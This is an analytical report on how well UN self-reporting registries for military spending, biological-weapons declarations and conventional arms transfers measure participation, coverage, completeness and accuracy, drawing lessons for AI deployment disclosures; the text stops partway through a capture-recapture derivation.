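# What UN Self-Reporting Registries Reveal About the Reliability of AI Deployment Disclosures

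## What a self-reporting registry is, and how the three UN registries work

A self-reporting registry is a standing record filled in by the parties whose conduct it describes. Governments fill in the three that the United Nations keeps on military matters. The UN Report on Military Expenditures (here the UN military expenditure report) began in 1981 and holds yearly returns of defence spending. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans germ and toxin weapons, agreed in 1986 to declare certain laboratories and disease outbreaks to one another each year. The UN Register of Conventional Arms (the UN arms register) dates from 1991 and lists exports and imports of tanks, aircraft, missiles and other weapons. No treaty obliges a government to file in any of the three, and no UN office is responsible for checking whether entries are true.

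Much of what the public knows about artificial intelligence (AI) in use also comes from the organizations that supply or use it. An AI deployment register is a list of AI systems in use, filed by the bodies that use or supply them. A developer disclosure is anything an AI company publishes about its models, their risks and their use. An AI incident registry is a record of harms or near-harms involving AI systems, and it is self-reporting to the extent that the companies and agencies involved supply the reports. All three are new, whereas the UN registries have been running for more than thirty years, long enough to show what governments do when they write their own entries.

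### Inspection, licensing and outside databases

Inspection and licensing produce similar-looking information in different ways. In an inspection, someone other than the reporter goes to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines self-reporting with inspection. Its members file declarations, and inspectors then visit sites. Under licensing, a government must authorise an arms export before the weapons leave, and it can refuse, whereas a registry entry describes a delivery that has already happened.

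An outside observer's database differs from a self-reporting registry because the observer, not the government, writes the entries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), for example, keeps its own record of the world's arms transfers, which covers governments whether or not they report anything. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) told governments in that year's request for reports that it had worked with SIPRI to draw up sample military spending returns for most UN members. A sample becomes an entry in the UN registry only when the government it covers files it.

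### Military spending, 1981

Governments have tried since the days of the League of Nations to reach a general agreement to cut military budgets. They have not succeeded, but their attempts produced a form for reporting military spending. In 1978 the UN General Assembly asked for a draft of the form to be tested with volunteer states that kept their accounts in different ways. The General Assembly's *Reduction of Military Budgets* (resolution 35/142 B), adopted in December 1980, recommended that every state complete the form once a year and submit its first report by 30 April 1981 if possible. The reasoning was that states could hardly agree to balanced cuts before they knew what each of them spent.

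The Assembly already saw that budgets are hard to compare across countries and years, and that an agreement to reduce them would need some means of verification. It asked a group of experts to work on both problems. In 1982 it repeated that any treaty to reduce military budgets would need rules for defining, reporting, comparing and verifying expenditure, but no such treaty followed. According to UNODA's *Military Expenditure*, the aim of cutting budgets gradually gave way to openness and trust between states, so the reporting form, designed to prepare for disarmament, is now an end in itself.

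Under the current resolution, from December 2025, governments are asked to report their spending for the latest fiscal year for which they have data, again by 30 April. A government picks one of four templates, which UNODA lists as standardized, simplified, single-figure and nil. One government can therefore break its spending down in detail while another enters a single total, and both count as having reported. A government may also reuse a report it prepared for another international body, and may add remarks to explain its figures. Governments file through a password-protected website, and the returns then appear in a public online database.

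### Biological declarations, 1986 and 1991

The BWC entered into force in 1975 without any system of verification. British diplomats, who wrote the early drafts, had doubted that one could work, since the same organisms, equipment and skills are used for both vaccines and weapons. Members renewed their calls for binding verification after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which Western governments blamed on a weapons facility, and American allegations in 1981 of toxin use in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Many preferred to wait for the chemical weapons treaty, then under negotiation, and copy its model. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study by Filippa Lentzos for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the declarations as the resulting compromise, meant to serve until members agreed on a verification protocol,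 which they never did.

Their official name is confidence-building measures. At the Second Review Conference, in September 1986, members agreed to exchange information on high-security laboratories, on unusual outbreaks of disease, on the publication of research and on contacts between scientists. Experts from 39 states met the next spring to design the forms. They set a yearly deadline of 15 April, with each declaration covering the previous calendar year. In 1991 the Third BWC Review Conference added biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories, and in 2011 members dropped the form on scientific contacts. Six forms remain:

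- Form A: laboratories with the highest level of containment, and national biodefence research
- Form B: outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern
- Form C: publication of research relevant to the treaty
- Form E: laws and regulations
- Form F: past offensive and defensive programmes
- Form G: vaccine production facilities

The biodefence part of Form A is the most detailed. The 1991 version covers the programme's aims and funding and the share of the money that goes to contractors, and it includes a separate sheet for each main facility. That sheet covers floor area at each containment level, numbers of military and civilian staff, the micro-organisms studied and any outdoor work with biological aerosols. Even so, CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reported from the talks in Geneva that most people who follow the treaty agree the declarations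 lack the detail to show whether a member is complying.

At first the UN's disarmament department received the declarations and forwarded them to all members in their original languages. The treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, took over after 2006. It sends out a reminder three months before the deadline, posts the returns on a website and counts them, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 interview study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University, found no formal capacity under the treaty to summarise or synthesise the returns. Each member has to do that for itself, if it has the staff.

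### The arms register, 1991

The arms register began with worries about "excessive and destabilizing" build-ups of weapons and about governments misreading one another's intentions. The UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), adopted by 150 votes to none with two abstentions, established the register from 1 January 1992. The first returns, on transfers during 1992, were due by 30 April 1993. The deadline has since moved to 31 May.

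A government reports how many items it exported and imported in each of seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The categories are defined by physical characteristics. In 1991 a tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres. A warship had to displace at least 850 tonnes unless it fell under another category, so a smaller patrol boat was excluded however well armed it was. Groups of government experts have since revised some descriptions, and the two aircraft categories now include armed drones. UNODA calls the current scope "7+1" because governments are also asked to report transfers of small arms and light weapons, from pistols to portable anti-aircraft launchers.

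In the arms register, an importer must name the supplying state. An exporter names the recipient, and also the state of origin if the weapons were made elsewhere. One sale should therefore produce entries from two governments, which a reader can compare. This check is called a mirror comparison. The arms register is the easiest of the three to test from its own contents, because military budgets and biodefence laboratories have no counterparty who could file a matching report.

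Governments may add data on the weapons they already hold and on those they buy from domestic factories, but this counts as background information in the register. A country that imports its tanks therefore has more to report than one that builds them. UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) also points to licensed production, where a buyer assembles foreign-designed weapons at home and governments record no international transfer.

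### Does "politically binding" mean obliged or encouraged?

For two of the registries, the General Assembly "recommends" or "calls upon" governments to report, and they may legally decline. During the 1991 negotiations, the amendments in the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1991) would have added the word "voluntary" to the description of the arms register. The adopted text does not contain the word, but UNIDIR still treats participation as voluntary.

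The legal status of the BWC declarations is harder to classify. Diplomats often call them "politically binding", meaning that governments have committed to one another to make them but have not put that commitment into law. UNIDIR ranks them below the articles of the treaty and above wholly voluntary measures such as inviting foreign experts to tour a laboratory. Lentzos derives this status from the consensus decision of 1986 and concludes that the requirement applies to every member.

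Under that decision, as quoted by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, members "are to implement, on the basis of mutual co-operation" the agreed measures. Both camps can cite this wording, because "are to" sounds like an instruction, while "mutual co-operation" sounds like something a government may offer or withhold. The Third BWC Review Conference repeated the wording in 1991 and also "urge[d]" all members to submit information. It could have been urging them to take part in something optional or to meet an obligation they had neglected.

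In 37 interviews between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues asked diplomats and independent specialists whether the declarations are obligatory, and found substantial support for both views, including among national delegations. Those who see an obligation argue that a political commitment is still a commitment. They add that members adopted the declarations by consensus, just as they decide yearly financial contributions and the dates of future meetings, and that nobody considers those decisions optional. Others answer that the declarations appear nowhere in the treaty, and that without a legal mandate they are voluntary.

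The consensus argument seems the better one on whether members made a commitment, because a government that joined the decision can hardly say it promised nothing. But the treaty has no means of enforcing that promise, and a member that never files loses no rights. Some interviewees would make the declarations legally binding, while others would accept this only as part of a wider agreement that included verification.

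Members have not settled the point since. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair circulated in October 2025, names complete reporting as the "ultimate objective" but would encourage members in difficulty to file partial returns in the meantime. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), negotiators were still arguing over later versions in August 2026, with a last session due on 7–11 December and a review conference in 2027.

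### What an entry or a blank can show

The dispute affects what it means when a government files nothing. The government has defaulted only if filing is a duty; otherwise it has just declined to report. The same general problem applies to AI companies and defence ministries, since readers can't easily tell what to infer from an entry or a blank when the reporter controls the facts.

An entry records a claim by the government that knows the most about the matter and may have the most reason to distort it. The entry is more useful when someone else knows enough to contradict it. The other party to an arms sale does, but a foreign reader of a laboratory's staff numbers usually doesn't. A blank is harder to interpret, because the government may have had nothing to report, failed to collect the data, or chosen not to disclose it.

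A nil report states that there is nothing to declare, which distinguishes the first of these cases from the others. The military expenditure report has a separate nil template for states without armed forces, and UNODA asks for it because a global picture of spending has to include states that spend nothing. The BWC forms have had a cover sheet since 1991 with boxes for "Nothing to declare" and "Nothing new to declare", and a member without a biodefence programme is supposed to send what the forms call a "null" report. "Nothing new to declare" is the weaker statement because it relies on an earlier declaration, including any errors in it.

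A hypothetical example shows how much nil reports can change what a missing report implies. Suppose that 50 of 100 governments exported weapons last year, and that 20 of those exporters file nothing. If the 50 non-exporters also file nothing, 70 governments have not reported, and 20 of them (29%) are exporters. If 40 of the non-exporters file honest nil reports, only 30 governments have not reported, and two-thirds of them are exporters. The exporters behave the same way in both cases, but a missing report is more likely to mean unreported exports in the second case because most of the non-exporters have filed.

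Restricted reports, which only other members of the scheme may read, leave a different kind of gap in the public record. All entries in the arms register are public today, although the founding resolution promised access only to representatives of UN member states. Under the separate Arms Trade Treaty, members can keep their yearly reports among themselves. BWC declarations are restricted unless the member that files them decides otherwise, and under a 2006 rule nobody may circulate a declaration further without that member's express permission. Shearer and colleagues note that Belgium and the United States each filed both a public and a restricted version for 2023. An outsider who finds no public declaration from a country can check the secretariat's participation figures to see whether it filed, but the figures don't show what it declared.

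## Participation, coverage, completeness and accuracy, measured on military spending reports

UN officials usually judge a registry by how many governments send in a report. That number covers only one of four things a reader needs to know before relying on the entries:

- Participation: the share of those asked to report who file a report
- Coverage: the share of the total activity (money, weapons, AI systems) that belongs to those who file
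- Completeness: the share of what a filed report should contain that it does contain
- Accuracy: the share of the entries made that are correct

An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that 50 public agencies run 1,000 AI systems between them, and a register asks all 50 to list their systems. Only ten agencies file, but they are the big ones and run 800 of the systems. Participation is 20% and coverage is 80%. The ten agencies list 560 of their 800 systems, so completeness is 70%. The share of all activity that the register captures is then:

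share captured = coverage × completeness = 80% × 70% = 56%

If 90% of the entries are correct, the register describes 504 of the 1,000 systems correctly, or about 50%.

The multiplication works because the filers' total cancels out: 800/1,000 × 560/800 = 560/1,000. Completeness must therefore be calculated from all the filers' combined activity, since averaging the ten agencies' separate scores would give a small agency's omissions the same weight as a large one's. Participation is not part of the formula. If the 40 small agencies filed perfect reports and the ten big ones filed nothing, participation would rise to 80% while the share captured fell to 20%.

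### Participation: 47, 62 or 66 governments

The UN Secretary-General collects each year's military spending returns in one document. The July 2025 edition, the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), reproduces returns from 62 of the UN's 193 members, a participation rate of 32%. To encourage participation, UN staff sent a written request in February and email reminders in March and April, and held an online training session with SIPRI, which keeps its own data on military spending.

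The filing dates printed beside each country show that only 47 of the 62, or 24% of members, met the 30 April deadline. Others filed after the document came out, and the total for 2025 had reached 66, or 34%, by the following February, according to UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026).

Whether participation is rising depends on which of these counts one compares. The 2025 document has a table with 62 reports for that year, 57 for 2024 and 64 for 2023 (UNODA's yearbook has 63 for 2023). The document's footnotes mention three late reports for 2024 and five for 2023, and the library record for the United Nations' 2024 edition of *Objective information on military matters* lists 54 governments. Most likely, the 57 includes the three late reports and the 62 includes none. If so, the number of governments in the printed editions rose from 54 in 2024 to 62 in 2025. UNODA's later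 totals rose by the same amount, from 58 to 66. For the 2026 round, UNODA planned to publish the returns through an online database that updates as governments file, so the date of a count will matter even more.

Counting returns also gives equal weight to very different documents. Of the 62 returns, 23 use the standardized form, 23 use the simplified form, 7 are single figures, 8 are nil reports and 1 is in another format. That last return, from Qatar, is two sentences about how the military budget serves the country's defence and development, and contains no amount. Excluding Qatar and the nil reports leaves 53 governments that gave a figure, or 27% of UN members.

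### Coverage: about 22% of world spending

Measuring coverage requires a spending total from outside the registry, because the returns don't include what absent governments spent. SIPRI's *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (Liang, Tian et al., 2025) puts the world total at $2,718 billion and lists the 40 largest spenders. Five of the six largest are missing from the UN table: the United States ($997 billion), China (an estimated $314 billion), Russia (an estimated $149 billion), India ($86.1 billion) and the United Kingdom ($81.8 billion). Together they account for 60% of the world total. Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Poland and Canada are also missing.

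Nineteen of the 40 largest spenders gave the UN a figure. SIPRI's figures for them total $542 billion, or 20% of world spending. The other 34 governments that gave a figure are outside the top 40, where all countries together spent $197 billion, so coverage cannot be higher than 27%. Those 34 governments reported a little under $60 billion in total, converted at average 2024 exchange rates, which puts coverage at about 22%. Kuwait is also in the top 40 but filed a nil report. Adding SIPRI's figure for it would raise coverage by only 0.3 of a percentage point.

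A report from the United States alone would have raised participation by half a percentage point and coverage by 37 points. The eight nil reports raised participation by four points and, if they were all true, would have added nothing to coverage. Nil reports are still useful because they make the remaining missing reports easier to interpret, but collecting more of them would raise the UN's headline participation figure without covering any more military spending.

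Coverage also varies widely by region. Liberia was the only African government to file, and it filed a nil report, so the UN document contains none of the $52.1 billion that SIPRI records for Africa. In Europe, coverage is below 50% because Russia, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Poland, Norway and Denmark are missing from the document.

Some of the governments that don't file reports publish a lot about their military spending elsewhere. Liang and colleagues could itemise American spending, including $61.1 billion for F-35 combat aircraft and $48.1 billion for new naval vessels. Secrecy therefore can't be the only reason governments fail to file.

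SIPRI's total is uncertain because its figures for China and Russia are estimates and it omits several countries for lack of data, including North Korea and Syria. But this uncertainty has little effect on the coverage figure. If China spent twice what SIPRI estimates, coverage would fall from 22% to 20%.

### Completeness: what filed returns leave out

A government can fill in its chosen template completely and still disclose very little. Israel, which was at war in 2024, reported a single number, 172,769 million shekels, as the rules allow. The standardized form, by contrast, has 28 detailed expense lines and ten columns for the parts of the armed forces and their other tasks.

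Few of the governments that chose the standardized form filled in most of it. Cyprus and New Zealand gave totals without dividing them between army, navy and air force. Thailand filled in only the four main headings. The UN lists Kazakhstan under the standardized form, but Kazakhstan's return, as the UN printed it, is one sentence with one figure. France reported €17.0 billion of procurement without dividing it among aircraft, ships, missiles or the other types on the form. France, the only declared nuclear power in the table, also left the column for strategic forces and the row for nuclear warheads blank.

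A dash in these tables can mean either zero or missing data. Slovakia has a dash under naval forces because it has no coast. Mexico has one in the same column, but it does have a navy, and Liang and colleagues attribute part of that year's jump in Mexican military spending to extra money for it. Mexico reported a little over $10 billion, while SIPRI's figure is $16.7 billion. A separate ministry runs the Mexican navy, so the return may cover only the army and air force, but it has no note saying so.

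Other governments add remarks that explain what is missing:

- Japan gave budgeted amounts, not actual spending, "for technical reasons". It also left 224.6 billion yen of costs connected with US bases outside the table, equal to about 3% of the total inside it.
- Germany asked readers to add €267.3 million to its total, an increase of 0.4%.
- Ireland filed in March, before its figures for the year were final, and excluded the defence ministry's civil servants.
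- Uruguay left out the armed forces' health and pension services, without giving amounts.
- Montenegro left out pensions because they are not part of its military budget.

These remarks are useful because readers can correct for an omission once they know its size. The Czech return has a larger gap and no remark about it. It leaves the totals for personnel and operations blank, although the grand total implies that together they come to 77.5 billion korunas, nearly half of all Czech military spending.

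One way to estimate overall completeness is to compare the returns with SIPRI's figures. Eight of the large spenders reported in euros, so their returns can be compared using a single exchange rate, which averaged about $1.08 to the euro in 2024. Germany's figure includes the amount it gave in its remark.

| Country | UN return (€ billion) | UN return ($ billion) | SIPRI figure ($ billion) | Return as share of SIPRI figure |
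|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 22.7 | 24.5 | 24.6 | 100% |
| Belgium | 7.9 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 99% |
| Finland | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 96% |
| Netherlands | 20.1 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 93% |
| Greece | 6.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 88% |
| Germany | 70.4 | 76.0 | 88.5 | 86% |
| Italy | 29.4 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 83% |
| France | 47.2 | 51.0 | 64.7 | 79% |

Together, the eight returns come to 87% of SIPRI's figures. If the other reporters were equally complete, the UN returns would capture 22% × 87%, or about 19%, of world military spending.

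The 87% is a rough guide, because part of each gap comes from differences in what counts as military spending. SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor. Liang and colleagues put Germany's aid to Ukraine at $7.7 billion in 2024, but Germany's return lists less than €1 million under military assistance. If the aid doesn't appear elsewhere in the return, it explains more than half of the German gap. France left the row for military pensions blank, whereas Germany entered €7.3 billion and Italy €5.5 billion. Pensions may therefore explain much of the French gap, but they can't explain Italy's.

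Returns can also exceed SIPRI's figure. Australia's return totals about $40 billion, compared with SIPRI's $33.8 billion. The difference is close to the A$9.9 billion that Australia entered for pensions, which suggests that SIPRI's figure for Australia excludes them. An outside database gives a firm measure of a return's completeness only where both cover the same kinds of spending.

### Accuracy: the nil reports from Kuwait and Liberia

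Accuracy is the hardest of the four to measure, because outsiders rarely know the true figure. Nil reports are an exception, since anyone can find out whether a government has armed forces.

Kuwait filed a nil report on 17 March 2025. In the version the United Nations printed, the government says it "possesses neither armed nor military forces" and spent nothing on defence in 2024. Kuwait has an army, a navy and an air force. Liang and colleagues put its 2024 military spending at $7.8 billion, or 4.8% of its economy, making it the world's 35th largest spender. SIPRI (2026) estimates its 2025 spending at $8.1 billion.

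Liberia filed a nil report on 10 April with the same declaration. It also has an army, although its military budget is tiny compared with Kuwait's. Two of the eight nil reports were therefore false. The other six came from Andorra, Iceland, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Panama and San Marino, none of which has a regular army.

A mistake with the form seems more likely than an attempt to deceive. All eight nil reports have the same wording apart from the country's name, so the sentence almost certainly comes from the template. An official who chose "nil" to mean that Kuwait had nothing to submit would have produced this declaration. A deliberate lie would also have fooled nobody who knew that Kuwait has armed forces. An official may instead have wanted Kuwait to count as having reported without disclosing a figure, but Qatar did that without making a false statement.

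Whatever the cause, the UN printed both declarations without a query or a footnote. It could have noticed the problem, because UNODA and SIPRI had already prepared sample returns for most UN members. UNODA leaves checking to others. Its web page *Military Expenditures* says that by publishing the figures the UN "encourages their verification and analysis". Readers may catch an error as glaring as Kuwait's, but they would be far less likely to notice that a government had understated its spending by 10%.

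The two false reports are 25% of the nil reports but only 3% of all 62 returns. Measured in money, SIPRI's figure for Kuwait is 1.4% of its total for the 20 large spenders that filed. These are minimum error rates, because nobody outside the governments concerned can test most of the other entries.

Some reports contain errors in the table that are explained in the remarks. Montenegro, for example, put its army's spending in the column for naval forces and explained this in a note. Anyone who copies the table without the note will attribute 83% of Montenegro's military spending to its navy, which is very small.

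### Does SIPRI know more than the governments do?

These comparisons assume that SIPRI's figures are better than the returns, or at least independent of them, but SIPRI gets much of its data from the same governments. According to the notes that Our World in Data publishes with the SIPRI data, SIPRI cannot in practice apply its definition of military spending to every country, and in many cases it is "confined to using the national data provided". It then gives priority to keeping each country's definition the same from year to year, which helps explain how one country's figure could include pensions while another's does not.

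The UN returns and SIPRI's figures may even come from the same page of the same budget. According to UNODA, SIPRI's experts showed officials at an April 2026 training session how to prepare their returns from budget documents that their governments had already published. When Spain's return matches SIPRI's figure, the match is good evidence that someone copied the budget correctly, but much weaker evidence that the budget contains all of Spain's military spending.

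Iran did not file a UN return in 2025, but a return based on its official budget could have matched SIPRI's figure and still been far too low. Zubaida Karim, a SIPRI researcher quoted by the defence news site StratPost, said that official figures almost certainly understate Iran's spending because the government also pays for missiles and drones with oil revenue from outside the budget. SIPRI's table nevertheless lists $7.4 billion for Iran in 2025, without the brackets that mark an estimate.

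Russia's spending is also hard to check, because SIPRI's researchers can see the size of a budget category called "classified residual" but not what the money buys. SIPRI estimates that this category made up 73% of the country's national defence budget in 2024 and about 79% in 2025. Liang and colleagues thought Russia's true spending in 2024 was probably higher than their estimate.

SIPRI also revises its own figures, sometimes by a lot. In April 2025, Liang and colleagues reported that Mexico's spending rose by 39% in 2024. A year later, SIPRI put the 2024 rise at 71%. If the newer figure is right, Mexico's return was even less complete than it first appeared.

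But SIPRI's figures can differ from what governments report. NATO has stated that all 32 of its members spent at least 2% of national income on defence in 2025, the defence site SOFX reported, whereas SIPRI counts only 23. SIPRI researcher Jade Guiberteau Ricard pointed out that NATO members have a strong political incentive to show commitment to the alliance, "potentially through inflated figures". This incentive encourages over-reporting, which a researcher who looked only for hidden spending would miss.

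SIPRI's figures are therefore more useful for finding errors in a return than for confirming that it is correct. A large disagreement, as with Kuwait or Mexico, means at least one figure is wrong or the two measure different things, and a reader can usually work out which. Agreement proves less, because both figures may come from the same incomplete budget.

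## How complete the UN arms register is, and how missing entries are estimated

The UN arms register asks both the seller and the buyer to report a delivery, so it can appear in the register even if one of them files nothing. Researchers can also compare the two sets of entries to estimate how many deliveries neither side reported.

### Participation: down to 40 governments, then back above 70

*Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997) counts 82 governments that had reported by November 1993 for 1992, the register's first year. According to UNIDIR, participation grew to more than 120 governments, over 60% of UN members, around 2002. By the end of August 2022, only 40 governments (21%) had reported on their 2021 transfers. UNIDIR warned that this would be the lowest level in the register's history if no others reported.

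Other states filed late. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat, lists 65 returns for 2021, counting both the register's database and UNODA's website. The table compares the presentation's counts with early counts from UNIDIR, UNODA's yearbook and *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington.

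| Year of the transfers | Early count | Count on 23 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 (end of August 2022) | 65 |
| 2022 | 74 (2023) | 79 |
| 2023 | 65 (2024) | 72 |
| 2024 | 68 (5 October 2025) | 76 |
| 2025 | 72 (23 August 2026) | 72 |

Participation is most fairly compared at the same point in the yearly cycle. It rose from 40 governments (21% of UN members) in late August 2022 to 72 (37%) in late August 2026. UNODA's totals changed as late returns came in. Its yearbook lists 65 governments as filing in 2024, but UNODA (2026) later gave 71 for that year and 75 for 2025.

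Part of the recovery since 2022 comes from governments not having to prepare a second report. Starting that year, members of the Arms Trade Treaty could tick a box that lets UNODA use their treaty report for the UN register as well. Eighteen governments ticked it in 2022, but UNODA had not yet processed their reports when UNIDIR made its count. If none of the 18 had filed separately, the total of 40 should have been 58. For 2025 transfers, 41 governments gave permission, according to Nijs.

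Wezeman, George and Wezeman (2024), in *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia*, observe that many governments seem to file nothing when they have nothing to report, which also lowers the count. Viet Nam is an exception, with nil reports in 16 of the 23 years for which it filed. To make nil reports easier to file, UNODA accepts "rolling" ones, which remain valid for three years if a government does not intend to import or export major weapons in that time. A rolling nil report is partly a forecast, so a government that changes its plans has to remember to correct it.

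### Coverage: high in 2018, lower for 2024

A few governments export nearly all the world's major weapons, so the register can still cover most exports when fewer governments report. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, found that only 43 governments reported for 2018, but these included all of the ten largest exporters except France. According to SIPRI, the ten accounted for 90% of world exports in 2015–19.

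UNIDIR reached an even higher figure, 98%, in 2022. The 20 largest exporters, which accounted for that share of world transfers by SIPRI's estimates, had all published data on their exports, either in the UN register or under the Arms Trade Treaty. The figure is an upper limit on the register's coverage, because some of those governments may have published only under the treaty, and not necessarily every year. China, France and Italy did not file in the register for 2015, according to World Peace Foundation's *How big is the International Arms Trade* (2018). UNODA estimates that the register captures around 90% of the world's arms trade by volume, on the grounds that the largest exporters report fairly consistently.

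Large exporters have become less consistent in their reporting. Stohl and Bramlett name all 68 governments that had filed for 2024 by 5 October 2025, compared with 43 in the count for 2018. The list includes seven of the ten exporters that Wezeman and colleagues examined for 2018, but not the United States, Russia or France, so the register no longer included the two largest exporters of the earlier period.

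SIPRI's *Trends in international arms transfers, 2017* (2018) gives the United States 30% of world exports in 2008–12 and a larger share in 2013–17. If the US share is still at least 30%, exporters' returns without the US can cover at most 70% of the trade, and without Russia and France they cover less. UNODA's 90% figure could be right for 2024 only if importers' returns filled most of the gap or the missing exporters filed late. Eight more returns for 2024 had arrived by August 2026, but Nijs gives only totals, not the governments' names.

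### The US withdrawal of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, the US president ordered government agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the arms register among 31 UN organizations. The register has no membership, but the order defines withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding", so in practice American officials must stop filing. The list does not include the UN military expenditure report or the BWC.

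The United States had already missed the 2024 round when Stohl and Bramlett made their count, three months before the order. Its last known return covers 2023. American diplomats circulated it in February 2025 to members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body. That return, the United States Mission to the OSCE's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2025), begins with 30 M1A1 tanks exported to Poland. No American return for 2024 or 2025 is known, although the August 2026 totals are not enough to rule one out.

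The register loses less information when America's customers file their own returns. Poland filed for 2024, so its returns may still show the American weapons it receives. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not file, so an American delivery to any of them will now probably appear in neither country's returns.

Exporters' reports used to fill the gaps left by importers that filed nothing. Chalmers and Greene noted that most Middle Eastern governments filed nothing in 1997, yet exporters listed 484 tanks, 1,463 armoured combat vehicles and 28 combat aircraft delivered to the Middle East and North Africa. By then, no government in sub-Saharan Africa had ever reported importing major weapons, but exporters listed deliveries that year to Angola, Botswana, Cameroon, Eritrea, Rwanda and Sudan.

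American agencies still have their own export data. A State Department official told lawmakers that the United States had authorised more than $330 billion in arms exports in the last fiscal year, according to Lokmat Times' *US last year cleared $330 billion in arms sales* (2026). But this figure covers authorised exports, some of which may never be delivered, so it can't replace a list of weapons and recipients.

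A large exporter that stops reporting can later resume. China stopped filing after 1996, officially because the United States had listed deliveries to Taiwan, but it filed a report for 2024.

### How a mirror comparison works

To compare the two sides, a researcher takes all the exporters' entries for one year and then:

1. Sets aside every entry whose buyer filed no return, because there is nothing to compare it with.
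2. Looks in each remaining buyer's return for an entry with the same seller, weapon category and number of items.
3. Divides the number of matches by the number of entries left after step 1, which gives the match rate.
4. Starts again from the importers' entries, to find deliveries that only the buyer listed.

Chalmers and Greene compared exporters' and importers' returns filed in 1997. Exporters listed 152 transfers, of which 96 went to governments that had also filed. Only 40 of those 96 matched the importer's information, a match rate of 42%. The other 56 could not be checked because the importing governments had not filed, so importers confirmed just 26% of the 152 transfers. The United States had a match rate of 18%, the lowest of any significant exporter.

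These figures do not mean that 58% of the testable entries were false, because two honest officials can describe the same delivery differently. If a ship leaves port in December and arrives in January, the seller and the buyer may enter its cargo under different years. The experts who prepared the register in 1992 chose not to define a "transfer", and governments have since used their own definitions. Wezeman (2003) reports in *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* that until 2002, the United States left out most weapons it leased or lent, because legal title had not changed hands. Its returns therefore omitted most of the warships it sent abroad.

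The weapon categories cause further mismatches. Many governments leave out training aircraft that can carry weapons, although the definition covers them. Officials also put weapons in the wrong category or list planned deliveries as completed. In many countries the foreign ministry files the return but depends on customs and the defence ministry for the data, and their figures may not agree.

Some mismatches are too large for such explanations. Hungary reported importing 100 T-72 tanks from Belarus in 1996, but Belarus, which probably omitted a real sale, reported no exports to Hungary in that year or any earlier one. Turkmenistan listed 530 tanks, 543 armoured combat vehicles and 134 combat aircraft, among other weapons, as exports to Russia, which listed none of them as imports. Chalmers and Greene suspected that Turkmenistan had entered its own stock of weapons in the export section. If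 so, it reported exports that never happened, but the match rate does not distinguish false entries like these from omissions like Belarus's.

In 2003 Wezeman, of SIPRI, thought that many mismatches were minor and that the UN could correct them by asking governments, if it had the authority to do so. But in a 2020 SIPRI study, Wezeman and colleagues concluded that inconsistencies usually point to substantial omissions, deliberate or not. They often found returns that contradicted what the same government, or the other party to the sale, had published elsewhere. Occasionally a return listed more weapons than other sources suggested. Comparing several years together would help to distinguish omissions from differences in dates, which should disappear once the later entry is included.

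A match does not prove that the entries are accurate either. Chalmers and Greene considered some disagreement healthy, because consistently perfect matches can mean that two governments agreed on their entries in advance. Matching entries may also omit the same fact, such as whether the weapons were new or used. Wezeman used other sources to identify at least 85 of the 192 entries for 2001 as second-hand weapons, but only Jordan, in one entry, reported that the weapons were used.

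Reusing treaty reports has made some transfers harder to compare. In its treaty report for 2024, Norway listed several exports of major weapons as going to "multiple states", and Sweden withheld the names of the countries that supplied its imports. Italy, Peru and South Korea reported authorised imports of major weapons, which may not have arrived. All five gave UNODA permission to use these reports, according to Stohl and Bramlett. The box on the treaty form that gives this permission raises participation in the UN register, but it can also add entries that nobody can match with a particular delivery.

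### Estimating the transfers that neither side listed

The same comparison can give an estimate of how many transfers neither side reported. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that N transfers took place between governments that all filed returns. Exporters listed n1 of them, importers listed n2, and m appear on both lists. The method assumes that importers are equally likely to list a transfer whether or not the exporter listed it. In that case, the share of the exporters' entries that importers also listed should be about the same as the share of all transfers that importers listed:

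m / n1 = n2 / N

Rearranging this gives the two-source estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose exporters list 60 transfers, importers list 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Importers listed half of the exporters' 60 transfers, so they probably listed about half of all transfers. If so, the total is about 100 (60 × 50 / 30).

| | Importer listed it | Importer did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter listed it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
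| Exporter did not | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different transfers, so about 20 of the estimated 100 appear in neither. By this estimate, the exporters' returns are 60% complete, the importers' 50%, and the two combined 80%.

The assumption behind the formula is doubtful for arms sales, because a buyer and a seller often have the same reasons for secrecy. Suppose that exporters list a share *a* of all transfers, importers list a share *b*, and a share *c* appears on both lists. Substituting these into the formula gives:

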